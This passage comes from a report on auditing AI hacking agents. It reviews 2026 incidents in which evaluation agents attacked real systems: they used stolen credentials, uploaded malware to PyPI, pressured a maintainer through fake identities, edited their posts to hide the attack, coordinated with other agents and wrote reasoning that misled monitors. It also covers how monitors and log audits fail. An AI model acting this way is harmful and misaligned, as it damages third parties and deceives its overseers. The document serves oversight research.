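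METR's team used roughly $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of the agents doing the analysis missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model reviewing the episode did not clearly explain that the description was deceptive.

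GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them about other agents, though they noticed no specific case. An overseer could reduce the risk by giving part of the work to another developer's model and comparing the results.

The researchers thought a competent person with enough time would have made fewer mistakes. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not have read them in six days. A hacking unit with thousands of runs will face a similar choice. People are probably best used to check the raw entries behind the few findings that matter most, such as whether an agent entered a machine outside its order.

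### Searching Anthropic's archive

Unlike Hugging Face's investigators, Anthropic did not know whether an intrusion had taken place when it began searching its old test records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It identified three intrusions the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The intrusions involved six of those runs, the earliest from April. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

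In August, while gathering transcripts for a separate review by METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the first search had missed. These runs also had internet access. Staff scanned them and found a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

Anthropic explained in September that the first search had relied on AI agents, partly because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search failed in choosing which transcripts to read. The January transcript was not among those Anthropic scanned in July, so a better reader would not have found it.

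The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four intrusions and no others of similar or worse severity.

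Anthropic already knew about all four intrusions when it began scanning the transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly suggests that the company needed the scan to find them.

The first stage was an improvement because it did not depend on what anyone believed about a test's settings. But it could flag a transcript only if some sign of the internet appeared in the text, and there might be none if an agent ran a script that contacted an outside machine and printed nothing. The second stage relied on a model's judgement. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the known incidents, they missed one because the agent's reasoning led them to classify its target as simulated.

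Finding the four known intrusions again is also a fairly weak test. A scan with only an even chance of finding any given intrusion would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic could better estimate the share of intrusions the scan finds by adding a few hundred artificial ones of different kinds to the archive and counting how many the scan found.

A hacking unit should also be able to prove that its search covered every run. It could compare the runs it searched with a list made for another purpose, such as the model provider's bills or the schedule of the machines that ran the agents. It would then need to explain any run that was on that list but missing from the search.

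The searches were possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk tests but had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. The January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic's July post is inconsistent about whether the victims had noticed the activity. Its account of the search says that the two organisations the company had reached had not detected it, and that the company was still trying to reach the third. A later comparison with OpenAI's case says that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", which implies all three. The first version is accurate. By September Anthropic had notified everyone affected, but its September assessment does not establish whether the third organisation had noticed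 before then.

During one intrusion, an agent uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real computers had downloaded and run it. PyPI therefore had a record of the attack's most visible step months before the attack became public, though Anthropic still had to tell PyPI about the incident behind the upload.

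### Edited posts and reused accounts

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine on 28 July, while the tests were still running. The data was going through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had also proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

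The institute then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automatic scans and human experts. In 10 of them, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not needed to break out of anything.

The public record was misleading. The agent behind the malicious code had created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Someone who read the page afterwards could have mistaken the exchange for an ordinary disagreement between several developers.

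Another difficulty was that an agent left messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same test, offering to cooperate and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and followed these instructions. Investigators could therefore mistake one agent for several people, or several agents for one.

An account name cannot identify the agent responsible when runs share accounts. Suppose run 12 creates a GitHub account on 25 July and run 31 uses it two days later to send a malicious file. GitHub's records would list both actions under the same name, and Tor would hide the address they came from. To attribute the second action correctly, an investigator would have to find the tool call in run 31's trace and match its time to the one GitHub recorded. The trace should also show where run 31 got the password. Without that evidence, the investigator might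 blame run 12 for the file or assume that a person had passed the password on.

OpenAI's investigators faced the same problem. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used these to give themselves administrator access again. Anyone who looked only at the access could have mistaken them for the first group returning.

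AISI could still reconstruct what happened despite the edits, because it had the agents' transcripts as well as the public page. A complete transcript contains both the original post and the command that changed it. GitHub also keeps earlier versions of an edited comment unless someone deletes them. The company confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, so AISI did not rely on its own records alone.

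SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit the student. The warning is useful evidence because it came from someone with no connection to the test, before the agent had finished hiding its actions.

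The student almost certainly recognised the malicious code before AISI did, though without knowing that a government test was behind it. The agent was still running when it answered the student, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alert. AISI says that it identified the behaviour through its own procedures, which is true of the incident as a whole.

Afterwards, AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left online. This protected other users but also removed public evidence. Investigators should save a copy of each page, with its edit history and the time, before anyone takes it down. According to OpenAI's report, staff preserved the files in the outside storage account before removing them.

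### The three investigations compared

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Agents' transcripts and messages, logs from the sandbox they used as a base, Hugging Face's platform logs | Archived transcripts | Transcripts, network monitoring, GitHub, people who dealt with the agent |
| Time to discovery | Hugging Face: about two days after the first secrets leaked. OpenAI: about nine days | About three months for the earliest of the first three, seven for the fourth | About three days |
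| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, though OpenAI had seen earlier warnings on its own network | Anthropic, though PyPI had removed the malicious package | Probably a student, then AISI's security team |
| What stayed unknown | How many actions the recovered logs omit, and why many agents stopped together on 12 July | Whether the third organisation had noticed, and whether the wider scan missed anything | When the agent understood that its targets were real |

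The times in the table depend heavily on whether anyone was watching. Monitoring at AISI and Hugging Face raised an alarm during the attack. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its three earliest-reported intrusions, but nobody had read them with this question in mind.

An investigation of a state operation would usually have less evidence. OpenAI could contact Hugging Face and compare credentials, and AISI could ask GitHub for help. An agency that had secretly entered a foreign server could hardly ask the owner for its logs. It could tell its agent to copy the server's login history before leaving, but the reviewer would then depend on the agent for both of the records being compared.

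Victims sometimes publish what they find, as Hugging Face did four days before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. A reviewer with a security clearance could regularly compare such reports with the agency's logs, looking for matching addresses, files and times. If an agent deletes itself and sends almost no data back, the victim's report might be the only detailed record left.

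## Whether an agent's stated reasons and replays count as evidence

A reviewer who knows exactly what an agent did may not know why. The obvious place to look is the reasoning record, the text a model produces while working towards an action. Suppose the record for Order 17 shows that agent 3 wrote this just before entering server B: "This server probably belongs to the suspect too." A reviewer who accepted that as the reason would see the break-in at the clinic as an honest mistake.

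The sentence is most useful as a lead. Even if it's false, the reviewer can use it to look for a login on server B in the harness's log.

Reasoning text is also fairly good evidence of what information an agent had. If the dental clinic's name appears in the text, the model had almost certainly received it, and the reviewer can look for it in the recorded inputs. If a fact doesn't appear in the text, that is much weaker evidence that the model lacked it, because a model can receive a fact and never write about it.

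The agent's text is weak evidence on its own of why the agent acted. The agent might have entered server B no matter what it had written about the owner.

### Experiments with a known cause

The true cause of a model's answer is normally unknown, so researchers plant one and check whether the model reports it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent.

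The team also trained a model on tasks with a flaw that earned it points for wrong answers. The model exploited the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six kinds of task it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

These were short questions, and a model can use a hint without writing anything down. A hacking agent has to plan over hundreds of steps, so its written reasoning probably contains more of what it intends to do next. That reasoning may still be no more reliable as evidence of its motives.

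### How the 2026 investigators used stated reasons

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems in its accidental intrusions because it believed they were part of a simulation. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in August that Anthropic had the full reasoning text for the intrusions and considered it "highly probative". In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

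It had changed its mind after testing how Mythos 5 read the evidence during the run in which it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The researchers showed each tool result from that run, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled only about 1 percent that way, attributed 72 percent to the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but it explained that evidence away during the task.

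The researchers also interrupted the recorded run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88 percent of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. In another test, the rate rose from 13 to 27 percent when the researchers promised in the question that operators would not read the answer. An investigator who questions a model afterwards should expect the timing and wording of the question to affect the reply.

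Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the AISI incident, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainer was a real person. The researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers, all of which supported the false conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

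The trace can sometimes refute such an argument. In about a fifth of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's resemblance to the exercise's theme, but the agent had found it by searching for words that matched the theme. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* likewise describes the matches that led the agent to its targets as coincidental.

A stated purpose is more credible when the agent's conduct supports it. METR inferred from the reasoning of OpenAI's agents that they wanted to learn how their test was scored, and their conduct supports this. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to generate the secret codes that counted as answers. They held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes, so they needed information about the scorer more than they needed stolen answers.

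Reading an agent's stated reasons can also make a review worse. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5's reasoning misled the Anthropic monitor, which flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it saw the reasoning and about 50 percent when it did not. But in another intrusion, by an internal research model, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the commands and results, while the reasoning revealed the intrusion. A sensible approach would be to judge the actions first and read the reasons afterwards.

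### Summaries made by the provider

Many companies give customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the raw text. The summary may misstate the reasoning, which may itself misstate the cause of an action.

According to Lowenstein Sandler, AISI had only such summaries when it published its incident report in August and warned that they might be less faithful than the original text. AISI could not be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

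The summaries were still useful as leads. Willison (2026) reproduces one in which the agent plans to delay a comment from its second account "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". An investigator can check that plan against the times of the comments on GitHub. It is much harder to establish from a summary whether the agent thought it was deceiving a person or a simulated character.

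By November, Järviniemi and colleagues had the full reasoning for every model they studied. In one rerun of the incident, Mythos 5 considered hiding instructions in a public discussion. It wrote that the discussion was "presumably staged", but added in brackets that another participant was real. A summary could easily omit the bracketed remark, and a reviewer would then not know that the agent had noticed a real bystander.

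The team also used the full text to count how often models considered harm. Among runs in which a model continued attacking, 11 to 57 percent included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify such text, but call it crucial to understanding the incident at all.

Even investigators with the raw text may be unable to publish it. OpenAI allowed METR's team to print only thirty verbatim excerpts, so the team paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. An inspector's report should also mark summaries and paraphrases, since readers will otherwise take them for the model's own words. An agency's contract should list the raw reasoning among the records that overseers can request.

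### Replaying the recorded inputs

A replay gives the same model the inputs that the harness recorded to see whether it produces the same output. An accurate record can fail this test because the model normally picks each token at random, favouring those it calculates to be likelier. An operator can make it always take the likeliest token, but the calculated probabilities can still differ slightly between runs because computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. The order can depend on the type of chip and on how many requests the server is processing together.

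When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything afterwards then follows from a different text. If this happened once in 10,000 tokens on average, the chance of repeating a run of 50,000 tokens exactly would be

(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or less than 1 percent.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, largely solved the batch problem in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a model the same request 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the batch no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, the change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. An inspector could easily accept that delay, but a hacking unit might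 not want it during an operation.

A reviewer can also check which model produced a text without reproducing the text exactly. DiFR (2025), a method developed by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, runs a trusted copy of the model on the recorded text with the same random numbers, then compares each recorded token with the one the copy would have produced. The method could detect a heavily compressed version of a model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. This would help an agency that suspected its supplier of swapping models, but the checker needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies with closed models don't normally give their weights to customers.

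Neither technique shows that a stated reason is true. A perfect replay would reproduce a false reason word for word.

Replays also become impossible if nobody keeps the model. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but that may not cover an early version like the one behind its January 2026 intrusion. A hacking unit should arrange to preserve every version it uses, along with the items below.

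| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The reviewer tests a different model |
| Full input at every step | The model lacks facts that the agent had |
| Every tool result | Someone has to invent the target's replies |
| Sampling settings and random seed | A different output may be due to chance |
| Versions of the harness and the software running the model, and the type of chip | The replay may differ for technical reasons |

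The full input includes any compaction summary. When a run grows too long for the model to take in, the harness has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. In the AISI incident, the summary called real people "personas", so an earlier mistake had become part of the agent's instructions to itself. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones before their experiments. That was reasonable for testing the model's judgement, but a reviewer who wants to know what the agent read needs the original wording.

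### Changing one input and rerunning

To find out what caused an action, a reviewer has to change a possible cause and rerun the agent. In the Order 17 example, an inspector could restart agent 3 from the refused login 100 times with the original certificate, which named a dental clinic, and 100 times with one that named the suspect. If the agent tried the second account 80 times in each set, the clinic's name probably had little effect on that choice. With 100 runs per set, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points could be due to chance.

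Anthropic ran experiments like this on three of its intrusions. The percentages below are shares of reruns.

| Model and starting point | Change to the input | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI upload | Signs that the system was real | Reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but actions outside the test stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5, before the upload | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | None continued by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated one |
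| Opus 4.7, on finding a real company | Record of the company's web address, showing a years-old business | Contact with its systems went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7, same point | Banner forbidding access | Contact fell to 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7, same point | Operator's note forbidding access | No contact |
| Research model, where it had stopped its attack | None | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |

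Signs that it lacked authorisation affected Opus 4.7's behaviour, but the issue was almost absent from its reasoning. When Anthropic reran key moments, the model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5 percent of cases. A clear sign that it lacked authorisation still changed its behaviour far more than evidence that the company was real did.

The research model's result shows the risk of drawing conclusions from a single run. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, but the reruns suggest that the decision may have been luck. They show how the model tends to act in that situation, but can't establish why it stopped in the original run.

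Järviniemi and colleagues compared models' actions with their answers to questions about the same situation. They added up to 16 statements to the compaction summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every rerun. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 reruns. A correct answer from a model is therefore poor evidence that the agent would have acted on the same knowledge.

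All of these reruns have a weakness that a state inspector's reruns would share. When the agent issues a command that isn't in the original log, there is no recorded reply, and nobody can send the command to the real victim. Both teams had another model invent the replies, and the agent may notice. In 89 percent of runs in a separate set of simulated hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so the team left that model out of its main analysis of the incident.

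Reruns that start in the middle also include the agent's earlier actions, which may make the agent more likely to continue in the same way. Both teams used AI models to classify the results, and Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the absolute rates.

### What supervisors could have foreseen

An agent's stated reasons do not establish the intent of the official who started it, so if agent 3 wrote that it was attacking a clinic, that would not show that the official wanted it to. Lowenstein Sandler similarly writes of the 2026 incidents that whether an agent understood its targets were real does not settle any legal test of intent, but may affect how investigators judge foreseeability, supervision and people's response once they discovered the problem.

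A stated reason can matter even if it didn't cause the action, because a supervisor could have read it as a warning. Early in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the concern and published the package roughly 1,300 actions later, after trying to obtain a phone number and cryptocurrency. Anyone following the run would have had plenty of time to stop it, and the agent's actions alone should have raised questions.

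A reviewer must also establish who could see the reasoning, and when. If the clinic's name had appeared in reasoning on officer 8's screen before the approval at 02:19:30, the officer would have had notice of it. If the text was only in a log that nobody was watching, the reviewer would have to ask whether the unit should have monitored that log.

Published tests can make later failures easier to foresee. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) found that the model frequently reasoned about the scope of its task but still often exceeded it. Anthropic found that a reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. A unit that knew of these results but stated the limits of Order 17 only at the start would struggle to argue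 that it could not have foreseen the login to server B.

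## Checking logs against the rules by machine

An inspector can judge the five log entries for Order 17 by eye, but an agency running 1,000 agents could produce five million entries a day. Software can check them all if someone first turns the order's legal limits into conditions a program can test.

### Turning a legal limit into a test

The basic rule for a state intrusion is that every action must fall within a valid authorisation's targets, period and permitted kinds of action. Let L be the log and O the set of orders. The log complies with the rule if, for every action a in L, there is an order o in O such that

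V(o, tₐ) ∧ mₐ ∈ Mₒ ∧ sₒ ≤ tₐ ≤ eₒ ∧ kₐ ∈ Kₒ

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∈ means "is one of". The action's time, machine and kind are tₐ, mₐ and kₐ. The order covers the machines in Mₒ and the kinds of action in Kₒ, from time sₒ to time eₒ. V(o, tₐ) is true if the order was in force at tₐ, meaning that someone authorized to sign it had done so and nobody had withdrawn it.

Filling in these sets takes legal judgement. Order 17 allows the police to enter server A and copy its messages, but it doesn't mention settings files. A lawyer has to decide whether reading these files is a normal part of looking for messages, and so whether to include it in Kₒ. The program will apply that decision to every later entry, so a mistake could affect thousands of results.

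Suppose the lawyer adds it. The table applies the formula to two entries from the Order 17 log and one extra entry, in which agent 3 copies 30 messages from an address that the log doesn't link to any machine.

| Entry, 4 March | Order in force? | Machine covered? | Within the period? | Kind permitted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:07, read a settings file on server A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
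| 02:19:33, copied the mail archive on server B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Breach |
| 02:24:10, copied 30 messages from an unidentified machine | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Undecidable |

An action is a breach if any answer is "no", even if another is "unknown". If no answer is "no" but at least one is "unknown", the action is undecidable.

The formula has a loophole because it accepts any order that fits the action. If another team had an order for server B, agent 3's copying would pass even though nobody working on Order 17 knew about that order. A stricter version would test each action only against the order named in its log entry.

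### What to do with an incomplete log

When a program cannot decide from the log whether a rule was broken, its result is more useful if it also reports what is missing. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) describe such an algorithm in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*. It checks as much of a rule as the log allows and returns a "residual policy", the part still to be checked. They developed it for HIPAA, the US health privacy rule, which limits when hospitals and insurers may pass on patients' information.

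Suppose Order 17 also required any copying to be necessary for the investigation. The rule for each act of copying would then be

in scope(a) ∧ necessary(a)

For the mail on server B, the first condition is false, so the whole rule is false. The program reports a breach, and nobody has to consider whether the copying was necessary. For messages copied from server A, the first condition is true and drops out, which leaves only "necessary(a)". The program leaves "necessary" undefined and returns the question for a person to answer.

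Both conditions remain open for the unidentified machine. If the hosting company later confirms that the address belongs to server A, the inspector adds that fact to the log and runs the program on the residual policy, leaving only the question of necessity open.

Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes and gives correct answers, but those answers depend on what the log contains. If an approval is missing from a log that may be incomplete, the program should return "unknown" rather than "no". The overseer, not the unit, should decide whether the program may treat the log as complete.

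### Rules about sequence and deadlines

Many legal rules depend on the order of events. Temporal logic can express them by adding symbols for time: □ means "always", ◆ means "at some earlier time" and ◇ means "at some later time". A rule that an officer must approve any copying from a machine m in the ten minutes beforehand becomes

□ ( copy(m) → ◆[0, 10 min] approve(m) )

where → means "if the first, then the second".

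A program called a monitor reads the log in time order and keeps a list of approvals from the past ten minutes. When it reaches an entry for copying, it looks for a matching approval on the list. For the entry at 02:19:33, it would find the approval officer 8 had given three seconds earlier. But the officer's screen named no server, so the approval would not match server B, and the monitor would report a breach. If the author of the rule had left out m, the monitor would have accepted the approval and reported no breach.

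Deadlines work in the same way. The US duty to notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, x, becomes

□ ( end(x) → ◇[0, 48 h] notice(x) )

If no notice has appeared after 20 hours, the result is still open. It becomes a pass when the notice appears, or a breach if none appears within 48 hours.

A duty without a deadline is harder to check because a log can show that an agent has removed its tools from a server, but not that it never will. Logicians call a rule a safety property if one bad entry can break it, and a co-safety property if a finite series of entries can satisfy it. Garg and colleagues prove that their algorithm effectively enforces both kinds, provided the log records every relevant action.

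Machines can check even large logs against rules. In *Scalable Offline Monitoring* (2014), David Basin and colleagues split logs into slices and checked them in parallel against temporal rules. Their real-world logs held 400 GB of relevant data, about as much as 1,000 hacking agents might produce in four days.

Unsynchronised clocks can also cause a monitor to put events in the wrong order. The clock on server B was more than four minutes slow, so a monitor would place the copying before the approval if it took the copying time from that server and the approval time from the unit.

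### Blocking beforehand and checking afterwards

If the harness applies the formula before each action, it can stop agent 3 from logging in to server B. An inspector who applies the formula to the log the next day can only find out that the agent has already read a clinic's mail.

Nian and colleagues argue that a system needs its code inspected before use and its actions checked both during and after a run, because each stage offers different evidence. Before a run, reviewers can examine the code but not what the agent will do with it. During the run, the harness can stop an action but has little information from outside its own system. Afterwards, investigators can combine records from several systems but can't recover what nobody recorded.

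Blocking works well for rules about what must happen before an action, such as an approval. It can't enforce a duty to notify Congress, because there is no action to block. It also requires an immediate decision when facts are unknown. An inspector can leave the unidentified machine undecided until the hosting company replies, but the harness must either pause the agent or let it continue. A unit in the middle of an operation may prefer to let it continue.

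The later check adds little if it relies on the same list of targets as the harness. If an officer typed server B into the list for Order 17 by mistake, the harness would allow the login and the audit program would report the login as in scope. An overseer should therefore make its own list from the signed order.

### Where formal rules stop

Some legal conditions can't be expressed as fields in a log. Necessity depends partly on alternatives that nobody tried, such as asking an email provider for the messages. Proportionality requires weighing the harm of an intrusion against the seriousness of the suspected crime, and neither has an agreed scale. Good faith depends on what an officer believed.

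Whether a server belongs to the suspect is a question of fact, but the evidence may conflict. For example, its certificate might name a dental clinic while the suspect pays for the server.

An agency can replace a condition that is hard for a program to test with one that is easy to test, for example by requiring the officer to enter a reason. The program can then confirm that the officer entered a reason, but not that the reason is a good one.

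The FBI had this problem with its searches of foreign-intelligence data, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). In 2019, the bureau began requiring staff to justify searches for Americans before opening the results, but it let them pick a justification from a menu. In 2021, the court that supervises these searches doubted whether a menu choice gave the facts behind a search, and the FBI then made staff write the reason in their own words. Some still found ways to open results without entering a reason, so in September 2023 the bureau began requiring staff to enter it before running the search.

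### Language models as auditors

A language model can read written reasons and compare them with the other evidence. For Order 17, an overseer could give a model the order, the log and the clinic's certificate, then ask whether the evidence supported treating server B as the suspect's. The model should cite the entries it relied on so that a person can check them.

Published tests mostly measure how well models detect misbehaving agents. In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues had agents carry out ordinary tasks, some with a harmful secret task added, and asked other models to pick out the harmful runs. The best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.87, which means it would rate a randomly chosen harmful run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 87 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

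An overseer also needs to know how many false alarms a monitor raises. Neil Kale and colleagues, in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), measured detection with the false alarm rate fixed at 1 percent. Having people review only the runs that the monitor had flagged improved the detection rate by about 15 percent. They also found that monitors became much less reliable when the agent knew it was being monitored. A state hacking agent might well know this, since its instructions could mention the log.

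The PyPI run of 2026 is less encouraging. Anthropic's monitor flagged about 50 percent of actions when it couldn't see the agent's reasoning, but 1 percent when it could. An officer's written justification could mislead an auditor in the same way. It would be safer to have one model judge the actions without the justification and another with it, then send any disagreement to a person.

The FBI planned to launch a more modest tool, the Query Assistant, in August 2025. It rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk before anyone runs it, partly by comparing the search with past breaches. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General could report no results because the tool was still in development. One witness feared that staff might give up on a proper search rated high risk when they only needed to explain it better.

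These studies do not measure how often a model misjudges necessity or proportionality. Measuring that would require a set of cases with agreed answers, and lawyers may not agree on them. An inspectorate could start with its own past decisions, but a model that matched them would repeat any mistakes in them.

### Why most alerts could be false

Even an accurate auditor can produce mostly false alerts when breaches are rare. Suppose agents take 10 million actions, of which 1,000 are breaches. An auditor that detects 95 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the lawful actions would raise 950 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

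True alerts: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

False alerts: 9,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Share of alerts that are real: 950 ÷ (950 + 10,000) ≈ 8.7%

The assumed false alarm rate is also optimistic, at a tenth of the 1 percent that Kale and colleagues used. At their rate, there would be about 100,000 false alerts, and fewer than one alert in 100 would be real.

Suppose an oversight office has six people who each read alerts for six hours a day, at five minutes per alert. They would need about 25 working days to read the 10,950 alerts. But 1,000 agents would reach 10 million actions in two days, so the office would quickly fall behind.

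Reviewing whole runs instead of single actions would not help much. If false alarms occurred at random, a run of 5,000 lawful actions would have a 99 percent chance of containing at least one, so nearly every run would need a review.

A better approach is to apply the exact rules first and use the model only on the actions they can't settle. Suppose the exact rules settle 99 percent of the actions and catch 800 of the 1,000 breaches. The model would then judge the remaining 100,000 actions, which include the other 200 breaches. At the original error rates, it would find 190 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly two-thirds of its alerts would be real breaches. The office would have about 1,090 cases to read, which would take two and a half days.

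That is nearly manageable, and grouping the cases by cause would reduce the work further. Breaches often come in batches because one bad decision can lead to many actions. At the FBI, for example, batch searches covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An inspector would need to understand the decision behind those searches rather than read 19,000 alerts.

The office also has to consider the breaches that the auditor doesn't flag. In the original example, the auditor misses 50 breaches among almost 10 million unflagged actions. If an inspector checked 1,000 of these actions at random, the chance of finding even one breach would be about 0.5 percent. Planting artificial breaches in the log is a much more practical way to estimate how many the auditor misses.

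### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) provides a real test of checking a secret programme's log against the law, though the programme involves neither hacking nor AI agents. It lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American service providers without a separate court order for each target. Because foreigners write to Americans, the agencies also collect some Americans' messages.

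FBI staff can search this data for a particular American's name, phone number or email address. Each search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts that make it likely to do so, and avoid retrieving unnecessary information. The FBI must record the search term, the date, who ran the search and the written justification. In 2018, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, found that the FBI had repeatedly broken the rules and not documented its reasons adequately.

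Changes to the search software seem to have helped. Until 2021, the FBI's main systems included section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. The bureau then reversed this default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Recorded searches for Americans fell from about 2.96 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the following year. One investigation into foreign hackers had inflated the 2021 figure, so the software accounts for only part of the fall.

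In April 2024, Congress tightened the rules with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. FBI staff needed approval from a supervisor or lawyer for almost every search for an American, and the Justice Department had to audit each search within 180 days. The department's lawyers reviewed 9,089 of these searches from the following year and found violations in 127, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent.

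| Problem | Searches |
|---|---|
| No approval from a lawyer | 49 |
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |
| Search broader than the approved version | 13 |
| No approval from the deputy director for a search about the media | 7 |
| Inadequate written statement | 3 |

A program could in principle have found 106 of these by comparing each search with its approval form. Only the 18 searches with too few facts and the three with inadequate statements clearly needed a person to judge the reasons. But the approval forms were not part of the FBI's outdated main search system, so auditors had to make many of these comparisons themselves.

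The FBI's internal unit for this work had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. It could attempt to check every search because there were only about 25 a day. It first obtained the logs of a second, less used search system in March 2025, almost a year after the new law took effect.

The full audits covered only searches that staff had labelled as about Americans. When Justice Department lawyers examined 11,165 searches labelled as not about Americans, they found 66 that were. One person using outdated guidance had run 37 of them. The error rate was low, at 0.6 percent, but a program that relied on the label would have missed all 66.

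### Searches that the log did not count

A more serious gap came from a filter in the main search system. After finding a foreign target's messages, FBI staff could choose from a list of people who had been in contact with the target and read that person's messages. The system did not count this as a new search, so it required no justification or approval and did not record it as a search.

Justice Department lawyers can't use the system themselves, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it and have found problematic functions over the years. They learned of the filter in August 2024 and told the court. They later concluded that each use was a search under the law and had probably included searches for Americans. The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025 on their instructions. It then changed the system to record each use and prompt users for the required information, and turned the filter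 back on later that year.

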